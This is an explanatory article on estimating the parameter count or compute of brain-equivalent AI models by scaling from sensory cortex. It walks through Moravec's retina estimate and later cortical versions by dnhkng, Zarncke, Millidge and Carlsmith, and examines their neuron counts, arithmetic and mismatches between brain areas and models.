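# Estimating AI model size from sensory cortex, and where the comparison breaks

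## How a brain area is turned into an estimate of model size

Estimates of AI model size from sensory cortex are rough calculations of how large an artificial neural network would have to be to match the human brain or part of it. The estimator picks a brain region whose work a machine already does about as well, often the part of the cerebral cortex that first handles vision or hearing, and compares its size with the machine's. The estimator then applies the ratio of the two sizes to parts of the brain that no machine yet matches. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a well-known early estimate from the retina in the 1980s. Others have since done the same calculation for cortex, using modern vision, speech and language models instead of Moravec's robot programs. Their ratios imply that the whole human cortex is equivalent to a network of about 13 billion to 16 trillion parameters.

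### Neurons, networks and their units

A neuron is a nerve cell that gathers signals from other neurons. When those signals add up to enough, it sends a spike, a brief all-or-nothing electrical pulse, along a fibre to other cells, which it contacts at synapses. Each synapse has a strength, which sets how much one neuron influences the next and can change with learning. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The cerebral cortex contains 16 to 26 billion of them, depending on the counting method, according to *Length of the Neurogenic Period*, a review of how the cortex develops.

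The cortex is a folded sheet, a few millimetres thick, that covers the outside of the brain. Anatomists divide it into areas, and many still use the numbers Korbinian Brodmann assigned early in the twentieth century. A primary sensory cortex is the first of these areas to receive signals from a sense organ. For vision this is V1 (Brodmann's area 17), at the back of the head, and for hearing it is A1, on the temporal lobe. Each hemisphere has its own V1 and A1, which complicates the arithmetic.

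An artificial neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Its parameters are the numbers set during training, mostly the weights of the connections between units. A weight is roughly analogous to the strength of a synapse. A "7B" model has seven billion parameters. Most current language models, and many vision and speech models, are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as fragments of text or patches of an image. Each layer first mixes information between tokens, in a step called attention, and then processes each token with the same weights.

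Parameters measure how much a network stores, and FLOPs measure how much computation it does. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of them per second. Applying one weight once takes two FLOPs, one to multiply the signal and one to add the result to a running total. Networks usually apply each weight many times, so a small network can need a lot of computation, and an estimate in parameters does not convert directly into one in FLOP/s.

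### The calculation in four steps

1. Pick a brain area whose job people understand fairly well, and count its neurons. Call the count A.
2. Pick a network that does a similar job about as well as a person, and note its size P, in parameters or in FLOP/s.
3. Divide P by A. If P is in parameters, the result is the parameter-to-neuron ratio.
4. Multiply by T, the number of neurons in the part of the brain that the estimate is really about.

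The estimated size M is then P × T ÷ A. Some versions measure the brain by volume or synapses instead of neurons, which changes A and T but not the formula.

M doubles if P or T doubles, and halves if A doubles. Errors of a factor of two in all three terms can compound to a factor of eight or partly cancel. If a smaller network could do the same job, P and M are too large. If the brain area does more than the network does, P and M are too small. The estimate also assumes that the model size per neuron is the same in the target as in the area used to set the rate, and counting cannot test this assumption.

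### Moravec's retina

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose it because scientists understood its function unusually well and because robot vision programs did something similar. The human retina has about 100 million neurons. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through several intermediate kinds of cell to the ganglion cells, whose million fibres form the optic nerve. Each fibre signals differences in light intensity, over space or time, in one small patch of the image. Moravec treated the retina's output as a million detections of edges and motion, repeated about ten times a second.

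A robot vision program of the period took about 100 computer instructions to make one such detection. A million detections would therefore take 100 million instructions, and repeating them ten times a second would require a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Moravec put the brain's volume at 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times the retina's. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, for the whole brain.

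The multiplier from retina to whole brain is uncertain. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre at that thickness is 0.05 cubic centimetres, and the brain is 30,000 times as large, so his factor of 100,000 requires a retina of only about a third of a square centimetre. The choice to scale by volume rather than neuron count matters more. Scaling the retina's one billion operations per second by volume gives 100 trillion for the brain, whereas the 1998 chapter's own neuron counts, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give a factor of only 1,000 and a total of one trillion. Moravec (2004) recounted in *Robot Predictions Evolution* how his estimate had changed. In the 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with switching in circuits and got about a trillion operations per second.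 In the 1980s he scaled up the retina by neuron count and got 10 trillion. In the 1990s he scaled the same retina figure by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion.

Moravec cross-checked his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the human brain against memory and chess. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about a byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS, the same ratio that ordinary computers have kept. But the byte per synapse was a guess, and a brain need not have the same ratio as a computer. For chess, Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, estimated that Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3 million MIPS computer when the machine reached world-champion level, about a thirtieth of his figure for a human brain. He found it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth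 of his brainpower to chess. That may be right, but nobody had measured the fraction independently, and a brain estimate ten times smaller or larger would have fit just as well with a different guess about Kasparov.

Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain assumes programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons, by whatever means are efficient. Spread over 100 billion neurons, it comes to about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he granted is probably too few to simulate a real one. This approach, now called the functional method, takes a part of the brain whose function machines can approximate and scales up from there. Joseph Carlsmith later applied it to visual cortex.

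### Parameters per neuron

The cortical versions use the same method with a different starting point. The simplest is *The UnReasonable Effectiveness of small LLMs*, a blog post by a developer who writes as dnhkng. To explore whether large language models (LLMs) small enough for a home computer are a fluke or a natural size for a reasoning machine, dnhkng paired three brain areas with three networks.

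The first pair is A1, which has about 100 million neurons, and Parakeet, a speech-recognition model with 600 million parameters, or 6 parameters per neuron. V1, with 140 million neurons, is paired with SAM2, a model that outlines objects in images and video. SAM2 has 224 million parameters, or 1.6 per neuron. For speech production, dnhkng paired Kokoro, a text-to-speech model with 82 million parameters, with Broca's area, a region of the frontal lobe that takes part in producing speech. dnhkng gives Broca's area about 100 million neurons, which makes 0.8 parameters per neuron. Broca's area is not a sensory area, so this pair extends the method beyond sensory cortex, and it also widens the range of ratios.

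dnhkng treats the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, as the brain's reasoning centre and estimates its size in parameters. Multiplying its 1.3 billion neurons by 0.8 to 6 parameters each correctly gives 1.04 to 7.8 billion parameters. The opening summary of the same post, however, gives the range as 1 to 13 billion and describes the fit with language models of 12 to 14 billion parameters as "a stunning alignment". A figure of 13 billion would need 10 parameters per neuron, but the highest ratio among the three pairs is 6. The cited models are about 1.5 to 1.8 times the size of the top of the calculated range. They are about five times the size of the middle of the range, which is 2.6 billion if the geometric mean of the three ratios, about 2, is used.

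A factor of five is acceptable for a ballpark estimate, and dnhkng acknowledges that this one is "highly speculative" and an analogy between unlike things. But dnhkng also uses the word "consistently" for the ratio, even though it ranges from 0.8 to 6 across the three pairs, a factor of seven, and three is a small sample from which to infer a constant.

The other half of the agreement, that 12 to 14 billion parameters is a natural size for a model, is also weaker than it looks. The evidence for it consists of test scores, such as the 84.8% that Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 scored on MMLU, a 57-subject exam on which human experts score about 89.8%. Good scores at one size do not show that the size is special. Models of this size also run on a single consumer graphics card, which dnhkng celebrates throughout the post and which gives developers a reason to build them that has nothing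 to do with the brain.

### From V1 to the whole brain

Gunnar Zarncke's *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* estimates computing speed instead of parameter count. It starts from the observation that image-recognition programs had become about as accurate as human raters, and pairs V1 with CoAtNet-7, an image classifier. CoAtNet-7 has 2.5 billion parameters and needs 2.6 trillion FLOPs to process one picture, or roughly a thousand FLOPs per parameter.

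Zarncke assumed that V1 processes ten pictures a second, which gives 2.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s. He took V1 to have 280 million neurons. The whole brain has 86 billion, 307 times as many, so scaling by neuron count gives it 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That is 80 times Moravec's figure, if one instruction counts as one FLOP.

Zarncke's second result, an estimate of the computation a brain would need in order to learn, does not match his formula. He took the 2 × 10^23 FLOPs used to train CoAtNet-7, scaled them up by the same factor of 307, and spread them over 18 years of life, or about 570 million seconds. He gave the answer as 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, but the formula gives 1.1 × 10^17, a little over twice as much. The slip is harmless in an estimate of this kind, though anyone who quotes the number should know about it.

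The step from V1 to the whole brain is more questionable than the slip. Zarncke's table gives V1 as 0.3% of the brain's neurons and 1% of its volume, so scaling by volume would multiply by 100 instead of 307 and give 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s. This would lower Zarncke's estimate, whereas switching from neurons to volume raised Moravec's. The difference arises because only about a fifth of the brain's neurons are in the cortex, and most of the rest are tiny cells in the cerebellum, a separate structure at the back of the brain. Scaling by neuron count assumes that each of these cells has the same computing power as a neuron in V1. An estimate for the cortex alone, at 16 to 26 billion neurons, would be between 1.5 and 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

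Zarncke introduced the estimate as playing around with rough numbers, and ended by withdrawing its main premise, that he had a brain region whose work algorithms already covered. V1 and the rest of the visual cortex do much more than label still pictures of 512 by 512 pixels. The eye has some 120 million rods, while such a picture has about a quarter of a million pixels, and the visual system also has to stitch together blurred fragments as the eye jumps about and follow how a scene changes. He nearly didn't publish the post. He also wondered whether to include later visual areas, V2 to V5, but excluded them to be conservative. Leaving them out raises the estimate, because the formula then divides the same network by fewer neurons.

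### How many neurons V1 has

dnhkng gives V1 140 million neurons and Zarncke gives it 280 million. The factor of two is the number of hemispheres. BioNumbers' *Average number of neurons in the primary visual cortex in one hemisphere*, an entry in a database of biological measurements, lists 140 million for a single side, with a range from 90 to 200 million. The figure goes back to the anatomists Leuba and Kraftsik, who in 1994 multiplied the volume of area 17 by the density of neurons in it. Zarncke's 280 million is the same average for both sides.

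The neuron count should include V1 in both hemispheres, because each hemisphere's V1 handles only the opposite half of the visual field, while SAM2 and CoAtNet-7 process the whole image. Counting both gives SAM2 0.8 parameters per neuron instead of 1.6.

The prefrontal figure of 1.3 billion, however, covers both hemispheres. For *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* (2013), Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues cut one cortical hemisphere from a 65-year-old woman into 101 slices, dissolved the tissue and counted the cell nuclei. They found 7.6% of the cortical neurons in the prefrontal region. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) gives about 8% for both humans and other primates. Eight per cent of a 16-billion-neuron cortex is 1.28 billion. dnhkng therefore divided by the number of V1 neurons in one hemisphere and multiplied by the number of prefrontal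 neurons in both.

Correcting V1 alone does not change the published range, because the new ratio of 0.8 matches the bottom end already set by Kokoro. The top end depends on the figure of 100 million neurons for A1, for which dnhkng gives no source. If that figure also counts only one hemisphere, the ratio for Parakeet drops from 6 to 3 and the top of the range from 7.8 to 3.9 billion parameters. The 12 to 14 billion models would then be more than three times the top of the range.

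The next table applies each ratio to 1.3 billion prefrontal neurons. Neither author applied the pairing in the last row to the prefrontal cortex.

| Brain area and neurons | Network and parameters | Parameters per neuron | Size for the prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, 100M (dnhkng) | Parakeet, 600M | 6 | 7.8B |
| Broca's area, 100M (dnhkng) | Kokoro, 82M | 0.8 | 1.1B |
| V1, one hemisphere, 140M (dnhkng) | SAM2, 224M | 1.6 | 2.1B |
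| V1, both hemispheres, 280M | SAM2, 224M | 0.8 | 1.0B |
| V1, both hemispheres, 280M (Zarncke) | CoAtNet-7, 2,500M | 8.9 | 11.6B |

If dnhkng had picked Zarncke's network to stand for vision, the calculation would have given 11.6 billion parameters, almost exactly the size dnhkng hoped to find. The brain figures are the same in the last two rows. Both networks perform respectably on images, but one is eleven times the size of the other, and the estimate changes accordingly.

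The estimate also depends on where the boundary of the prefrontal cortex is drawn. Ribeiro and colleagues counted everything in front of the corpus callosum (the fibres connecting the hemispheres) as prefrontal, which is 10% of the grey matter. Brodmann assigned 29% of the human cortex to the prefrontal region. At the same density of neurons, his larger region would hold about 3.5 billion neurons, and dnhkng's ratios would give 3 to 21 billion parameters, a range that does include the models in question.

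The figure of 140 million neurons for one side of V1 is uncertain, since V1 varies in size between people. Peters (1998) cites Leuba and Kraftsik's finding that the surface area of V1 on the right side ranges from 15 to 40 square centimetres among adults. Ribeiro and colleagues found over 90,000 neurons under each square millimetre of V1. Over that range of areas, this gives 135 to 360 million neurons per side, with the older average of 140 million near the bottom.

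Other methods give even higher numbers. Miller, Balaram and colleagues (2014), in *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, examined the brain of one chimpanzee and found between 650 and 695 million neurons in V1 on each side, using three techniques that agreed to within about 7%. That is nearly five times the standard human figure, in an ape with a much smaller brain. *Mammals Achieve Common Neural Coverage of Visual Scenes Using Distinct Sampling Behaviors*, which compares vision in mice, marmosets and humans, uses a surface of 1,470 square millimetres, a depth of 2.5 millimetres and 150,000 neurons per cubic millimetre for human V1, which gives about 550 million neurons. But the density comes from chimpanzees, monkeys and mice. Ribeiro and colleagues dissolved one human hemisphere and found some 58,000 neurons per milligram in V1. A milligram of tissue is roughly a cubic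 millimetre, so this is less than half the density used in the 550 million estimate. The direct human measurements point to a figure nearer the lower end, though they rest on few brains.

Zarncke's inputs have a smaller version of the same problem. He gave V1 280 million neurons and a volume of 11 cubic centimetres, which implies about 25,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. At the density that Ribeiro and colleagues measured, the same volume would hold around 640 million neurons, and his estimate for the whole brain would fall from 8 × 10^15 to 3.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. With 550 million neurons per hemisphere, it would fall to 2 × 10^15. Most of the plausible corrections to V1 add neurons, which lowers the estimate.

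### Counting synapses instead

Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, compared a network's weights with synapses because they are a closer counterpart than whole neurons. He assumed 1,000 synapses per neuron, the low end of the usual estimates, which gives the cortex's 16 billion neurons 16 trillion "parameters". At dnhkng's 0.8 to 6 parameters per neuron, the same cortex would have between 13 and 96 billion. Both considered the same brain and some of the same kinds of network, but their choice of unit alone puts their estimates a factor of a hundred to a thousand apart.

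Millidge next divided the cortex by function. He gave vision about 30% of it, or 3 to 5 trillion synapses, and hearing about 7%, or 0.7 to 1 trillion. For language he counted Broca's area and Wernicke's area, which serves comprehension. Together they occupy three of Brodmann's roughly fifty areas, and he estimated that they contain 400 to 700 billion synapses. But three areas in fifty is 6%, and 6% of 16 billion neurons is about a billion, not the 400 to 700 million he used, so on his own premises the language figure should be about a trillion synapses. The difference hardly matters because he was working in powers of ten.

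Millidge compared these totals with the best networks of the day. PaLM, a language model from Google, had 540 billion parameters, about equal to his count of synapses for language. The vision and speech models were far smaller than the corresponding brain areas. Stable Diffusion, which generates images that Millidge thought better than most people's mental pictures, has 890 million parameters, so the visual cortex has between 3,400 and 5,600 synapses for each parameter. Whisper, which transcribes speech almost without error, has 1.6 billion, and the auditory cortex has several hundred synapses for each of them. Millidge later put the visual cortex at around 100 billion parameters, "if not more", and described a gap of two orders of magnitude (a factor of a hundred). His earlier count gives a gap of more than three orders of magnitude.

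This result complicates the four-step calculation because it leaves no single ratio of parameters to synapses to carry over. Comparing language areas with PaLM suggests that a network needs about one parameter per synapse, while comparing visual areas with Stable Diffusion suggests one parameter per several thousand synapses. Millidge called himself pretty uncertain about the numbers and said he would be surprised to be wrong by more than one or two orders of magnitude, but his two ratios differ by more than that.

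Millidge considered several explanations. The image models might have an easier task than the visual cortex, which has to handle motion and two moving eyes. The brain cannot copy one set of weights across the whole visual field, as some networks do, so it must build the same simple detector repeatedly. Image generators work in many small steps, which may save parameters. Or the language models might have more parameters than they need, in which case their match with the brain was a coincidence resulting from bad training. He thought it unlikely that anyone could shrink them a hundredfold.

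About a year later he changed his mind. In *Addendum to the Surprising Parameter Efficiency of Vision Models* (2024) he argued that the puzzle was largely resolved, because developers had been "exceptionally bad at training small language models" and had since improved. Language models with 7 billion parameters or fewer now beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion. He thought the main reason was that older models had been trained on far too little text for their size, as DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model had shown. He now put human-level vision and hearing at 1 to 10 billion parameters and thought that language models of 70 billion covered most of the range of human ability, which left a gap of perhaps a factor of ten.

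Millidge concluded that the brain probably uses its parameters inefficiently, at least for sensory processing. He suggested that its data might be scarce and badly chosen, that biology might limit its wiring, or that its learning rule might be worse than the one used to train artificial networks. His conclusion depends on his judgement that the small vision and speech models perform as well as people, a judgement Zarncke had come to doubt for V1.

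dnhkng and Millidge drew opposite lessons from the same trend. For dnhkng, the strength of language models at 12 to 14 billion parameters was a sign that engineers were converging on the size of the brain's own reasoning machinery. Millidge saw a number that had dropped by a factor of ten to a hundred in a year and had no obvious reason to stop at any size the brain might suggest. His reading fits the calculation better, since P enters the formula as the size of whatever network happens to be good when the estimator sits down to write. The cortex did not change between 2023 and 2024, and the ratio did.

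## Whether the brain area and the model do the same task

Dividing a network's parameters by a brain area's neurons gives a meaningful rate only if the network and the area do the same task. The published pairings don't meet this condition, because V1 does not recognise objects and A1 does not turn speech into text, although both supply signals that those tasks normally use. Leaving out the other areas a task needs makes the model-size estimate too high, while ignoring the other work V1 and A1 do makes it too low.

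### What V1 and A1 contribute

A neuron in V1 responds to a small patch of the visual field and most strongly to an edge at a particular angle. V1 is the start of the ventral stream, a chain of areas that continues through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neurons further along the chain respond to larger parts of the scene and to more complicated shapes. *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* describes V4 neurons that respond to the curvature of an object's outline and IT neurons that respond to more complex shapes.

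DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, explain why recognition takes more than V1. A car casts a different pattern on the retina whenever its distance, angle, lighting or background changes. The brain has to give all these patterns the same label without confusing them with other objects. In V1 the patterns from different objects are still tangled together, like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, and each later area separates them a little more. By IT, a weighted sum of the spikes from a few hundred neurons is enough to identify an object with high accuracy. In simulations, a V1-like code did better at real-world recognition than a retina-like code but fell far short of people.

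Studies of brain damage support the same conclusion. Damage near the start of the ventral stream causes complete blindness in part of the visual field, while damage to IT can leave an animal able to see but poor at telling complex objects apart. DiCarlo and colleagues note that the deficits after IT damage are not always severe and that some studies found none, possibly because the animals could solve those tests in other ways.

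A1 has a similar position in hearing. According to *Reconstructing Speech from Human Auditory Cortex*, processing from the inner ear up to A1 yields a faithful record of how the energy at each sound frequency changes over time. Researchers think a neighbouring region, the superior temporal gyrus, helps convert this record into speech sounds. *Neural mechanisms of auditory categorization* reviews brain-imaging studies that found that categories such as speech, tools and musical instruments are represented in and around that gyrus but not in the core auditory cortex, which includes A1.

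Experiments with electrical stimulation test more directly which areas are needed to perceive speech. Hamilton, Oganian and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and distributed encoding of speech across human auditory cortex*, recorded from 636 electrode sites in nine patients. When they stimulated A1, patients heard sounds that were not there but could still understand speech. Stimulating the superior temporal gyrus impaired speech perception. In a separate case, a patient could still perceive speech after surgeons removed A1. Part of the superior temporal gyrus also responded to sentences as early as A1 did, so it may receive input that does not come through A1.

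*Language prediction mechanisms in human auditory cortex* reports a conflicting result. When researchers stimulated Heschl's gyrus, the ridge that contains A1, together with the adjoining groove, three patients had trouble repeating sentences and naming things from a spoken definition, though they could still name pictures. Both results come from only a few patients, so it remains open whether understanding speech requires A1, but neither suggests that A1 is enough on its own. *Intrinsic functional connectivity delineates transmodal language functions* reports that listening to speech distorted beyond comprehension strongly activated auditory cortex but had only a limited effect on the language network next to it.

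*The UnReasonable Effectiveness of small LLMs* pairs Parakeet with A1, but Parakeet outputs words, so a fairer neuron count would include at least the rest of the auditory cortex. Millidge attributed 7% of the cortex to hearing, or about 1.1 billion of its 16 billion neurons. With that count, Parakeet's 600 million parameters come to about 0.5 per neuron instead of 6, and the estimate for the prefrontal cortex falls from 7.8 billion parameters to 0.7 billion.

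### Deep networks against IT

The best-known test of whether a network does the same task as a visual area compared networks with IT. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), Cadieu, Hong and colleagues made 1,960 pictures of objects from seven categories, including cars, fruits, animals and faces. Each category had seven computer-modelled objects, and each object appeared in 40 pictures at random positions, sizes and angles. Every picture had a different background, usually unrelated to the object, so the background gave little clue to the category.

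Two macaques viewed the pictures for 100 milliseconds each. Electrodes recorded spikes at 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4, each covering a small cluster of neurons. The researchers counted spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after each picture appeared and averaged the counts over its 47 showings. They measured how well a classifier could predict a picture's category from the counts, and did the same with the internal activity of several computer models. A score of 0 meant chance and 1 meant perfect prediction. They varied how complex a rule the classifier could use, because a good representation should let a simple rule identify the category.

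Each deep network had more than a thousand noiseless features, while the electrodes sampled fewer than 200 noisy sites in each area. To make the comparison fair, Cadieu and colleagues cut each model down to 80 features, compared them with 80 recording sites, and added noise like that in the recordings. These changes lowered the best network's score from above 0.5 to below 0.35.

Three deep networks from 2012 to 2014 did better than the V4 recordings, and the best of them matched IT. When the researchers used single neurons instead of clusters, two of the networks beat IT. Two simpler models, built to imitate the main response properties of V1 and V2, scored close to zero no matter how complex a rule the classifier could use.

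The near-zero scores come from simulations of V1 rather than recordings, and the model leaves out some properties of real V1. The task was also deliberately hard, and the same simple models do well when objects vary less in position, size and angle. So the V1-like model lacked tolerance of changes in view, which is the main thing that an object-recognition network adds. V1 must carry the information that IT uses, but that information can't be extracted with a simple rule. An estimator who pairs V1 with an object-recognition network is therefore comparing the first part of object recognition with a system that does all of it.

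The best network matched IT but still did worse than people. People who saw the pictures for 100 milliseconds were right 85% of the time on average, against 77% for the network. The gap was probably wider than that, because the network's classifier had trained on 80% of the labelled pictures and the people had not. The test covered only seven categories and a single glance, which is a small part of what IT does.

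Using the whole ventral stream instead of V1 lowers the estimates modestly, by a factor of about 2.5. A Stanford lecture reproduces approximate macaque neuron counts from DiCarlo and colleagues' review: 190 million in V1, 150 million in V2, 68 million in V4 and 69 million across the parts of IT. V1 therefore has about 40% of the neurons in the ventral stream. If human proportions are similar, a V1 of 280 million neurons implies a ventral stream of about 700 million. SAM2 then has 0.3 parameters per neuron instead of 0.8, and CoAtNet-7 has 3.6 instead of 8.9. Zarncke's figure for the whole brain falls from 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s to about 3 × 10^15. Human IT may be larger relative to V1 than macaque IT, which would lower these figures further.

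### What a still-image network leaves out

V1 also serves tasks other than naming objects. It feeds the dorsal stream, a second route through the visual areas that processes motion and helps guide the eyes and hands. V1 neurons respond to colour and the direction of motion, and many combine signals from both eyes, which the brain uses to judge depth. Most of this processing is unnecessary for a model that classifies one flat image at a time.

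Kate Storrs, a vision scientist, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs* (2020) that naming the main object in an image is a tiny part of what the visual system can do. Vision describes a three-dimensional space of objects, with their materials, depths and possible uses, and she guessed that recognition happens only on top of that description. But she thought some of the apparent richness of human vision is an illusion, since people do not see sharply or in colour at the edge of the visual field.

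Joseph Carlsmith collected further evidence in his report on the brain's computing power for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). A mouse's movements predict activity in its V1, and V1's response to the same image changes with where the mouse seems to think it is in a virtual maze. Human V1 can fill in a stage of a movement that the eye never received. Neurons in the visual cortex also keep learning, while the weights of a typical image classifier stay fixed after training.

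In recordings from 307 V1 neurons in monkeys, the image explained more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of the neurons. In that half, it explained about 28% on average. The remaining variation includes random noise as well as the effects of other processing, so it doesn't follow that 72% of V1's activity serves other tasks. But the results make it hard to treat V1 as processing only the current image.

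The networks also receive less input. A typical image classifier takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or about 150,000 numbers, whereas the optic nerve has about a million fibres. Closing that gap would multiply the computation by about seven, if computation grows in proportion to input size. SAM2 covers a little more of what V1 does than CoAtNet-7 because it tracks objects through video, but it does not estimate their distance or select where to look next.

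### Carlsmith's visual-cortex estimate

Carlsmith tried to correct for the mismatch by guessing how much of the visual cortex does something like image classification. He started with EfficientNet-B2, a compact classifier that uses a billion FLOPs per image. Its top five guesses include the right label about 95% of the time on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. People can recognise about ten images a second, so he multiplied by ten to get 10^10 FLOP/s.

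He then needed the number of neurons in the human visual cortex. He found no good count, so he used 1 to 10 billion, or 1% to 10% of the neurons in the brain. He considered this a rough estimate and the top of the range rather high, since 10 billion is more than half of all the neurons in the cortex.

The calculation also requires guessing what share of the visual cortex's capacity goes into classifying images, and how much more computation than EfficientNet-B2 a network would need to classify them as well as people do. Scaling up EfficientNet-B2's computation to match human performance, then dividing by the share of the brain used to classify images, gives the total for the whole brain.

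| Case | Share of visual cortex used for the task | Share of whole brain | Extra computation for human level | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1–1% | 10 times | 10^13–10^14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01–0.1% | 100 times | 10^15–10^16 |
| High | 0.3% (1% of V1) | 0.003–0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16–3 × 10^17 |

In the middle case, for example, the corrected network needs 10^12 FLOP/s and represents between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the brain, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

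The highest result is 30,000 times the lowest. The correction for human-level performance contributes a factor of 100 to that range, the share of the cortex a factor of about 30, and the neuron count a factor of 10. The smaller corrections for human-level performance have some basis. A tenfold increase in computation roughly covers the difference in input size, and a hundredfold increase matches the computation used by BiT-L, a larger classifier that copes better with unfamiliar photographs. Carlsmith wrote that he "basically just pulled this number out of thin air" for the thousandfold increase.

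The share of the cortex is harder to defend. Carlsmith considered basing it on how much of the variation in V1 activity image classifiers can predict. He got at least 7% by multiplying half the neurons by the 28% of variation that the picture explains, then by the roughly half of that which a classifier can predict. But predicting some of an area's activity is different from doing that fraction of its work. He doubted that the question of what fraction a classifier does had an answer, and compared it to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" If the comparison is right, a more careful measurement would not help.

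Carlsmith gave these functional estimates less weight than his other main method, which counts spikes passing through synapses and gave 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. He did so because nobody knows well enough what the visual cortex is doing, the retina may differ from the rest of the brain, and the computation needed to reproduce either one fully is unknown. He concluded only that the visual cortex was weak evidence that the synapse-based range isn't much too low. To push the total well above 10^17, he had to assume that EfficientNet-B2 does about a thousandth of the computation required and that the full task occupies only 1% of V1. That is a reasonable use of such a loose estimate, but it assumes that a task can meaningfully be assigned a share of V1.

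### Which network counts as human-level

Networks of very different sizes can classify photographs about as well as a person. Zarncke used CoAtNet-7, which needs 2.6 trillion FLOPs per image, because it was among the best image classifiers of its time. Carlsmith used EfficientNet-B2, which needs a billion, because it was already roughly human-level. If Zarncke had used EfficientNet-B2 and changed nothing else, his estimate for the whole brain would have been 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s instead of 8 × 10^15, about 2,600 times smaller.

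The visual task also greatly affects how much compute a network needs. Carlsmith noted that EfficientDet-D7, which locates several objects in a picture as well as naming them, needs 325 billion FLOPs per image, over 300 times as many as EfficientNet-B2. EfficientDet-D7 has only 52 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as SAM2, so networks can rank differently by parameters than by FLOPs.

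"Human level" does little to narrow the choice of model, because a small network is enough if the test is ordinary photographs, but an estimator who demands robustness needs a much larger one. On ImageNet, one careful human annotator included the right label among five guesses 94.9% of the time, and EfficientNet-B2 matches that. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that controls for the usual backgrounds and viewpoints, image recognisers did 40% to 45% worse than on other tests. BiT-L later raised the best score to 80% with five guesses, using about 100 times the computation of EfficientNet-B2. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that networks beat people by more than five percentage points at identifying objects shown for a fifth of a second, but people generally did better once the images had been altered.

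The categories also differ in number and kind. People can probably tell apart more than 10,000 kinds of object, and one study that Carlsmith cites found that they know about 5,000 faces on average. ImageNet's usual test has 1,000 categories, including many dog breeds that most people could not name. Neither set of categories contains the other, so a single score cannot show whether people or models are better at recognition.

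Speech recognition is closer to human performance, at least in good conditions. In 2015 Baidu's Deep Speech 2 rivalled human transcribers on some recordings. The transcribers got nearly 6% of the words wrong in clear readings of audiobooks. The 600-million-parameter version of Nvidia's Parakeet, released in 2025, gets under 2% wrong on the same kind of test, but about 11% on recorded meetings. Zarncke had avoided using hearing for the comparison partly because machines could not yet follow one voice among many as people do. dnhkng's post describes its speech, hearing and vision models as human-level but gives no human or machine scores.

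Even within one family of models, size is largely a matter of choice. Meta released SAM 2 in four sizes, from 39 million parameters to 224 million, and dnhkng used the largest. In the updated 2.1 release, the smallest scores 76.5 out of 100 on Meta's test of following objects through video, and the largest scores three points higher. V1 has 280 million neurons across both hemispheres, so choosing the largest model instead of the smallest raises the number of parameters per neuron almost sixfold, from 0.14 to 0.8.

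OpenAI's Whisper has a wider range, from 39 million parameters to 1.55 billion. The extra parameters improve accuracy, since the largest version makes well under half as many errors as the smallest on clear speech. If A1 has 100 million neurons, the Whisper models have 0.4 to 15.5 parameters per neuron. Multiplying by 1.3 billion prefrontal neurons gives 0.5 billion to 20 billion parameters, which includes the 12 to 14 billion that dnhkng was trying to explain.

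*Neural Attention Maps Alignment in Vision Transformers and Mammalian Visual Cortex* compared Segment Anything, the predecessor of SAM 2, and several variants with recordings from mouse visual cortex. The correspondence was consistent across similar designs with different numbers of parameters, so it gives an estimator no reason to prefer one model size to another.

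## Neurons, synapses and parameters as units of size

A parameter-to-neuron ratio compares the connections of one system with the cells of another. A neuron corresponds to a unit in an artificial network. If each of 1,000 units receives signals from another 1,000, the layer has a million weights, so counting its units would understate its size a thousandfold. A weight is closer to a synapse than to a neuron, as Millidge recognised.

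### Synapses per neuron

Bente Pakkenberg and colleagues estimated in 2003 that the human neocortex, which is nearly all of the cerebral cortex, has about 150 trillion synapses, or around 7,000 per neuron. Most estimates for a cortical neuron lie between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses.

SAM2 has 224 million parameters, or 1.6 for each of the 140 million neurons on one side of V1. If each neuron has 1,000 synapses, that tissue has 140 billion synapses, or about 600 per parameter. If each has 10,000, the total is 1.4 trillion, or about 6,000 per parameter. SAM2 is therefore slightly larger than the brain area if parameters are compared with neurons, but hundreds or thousands of times smaller if they are compared with synapses. Including the other hemisphere doubles the number of synapses per parameter.

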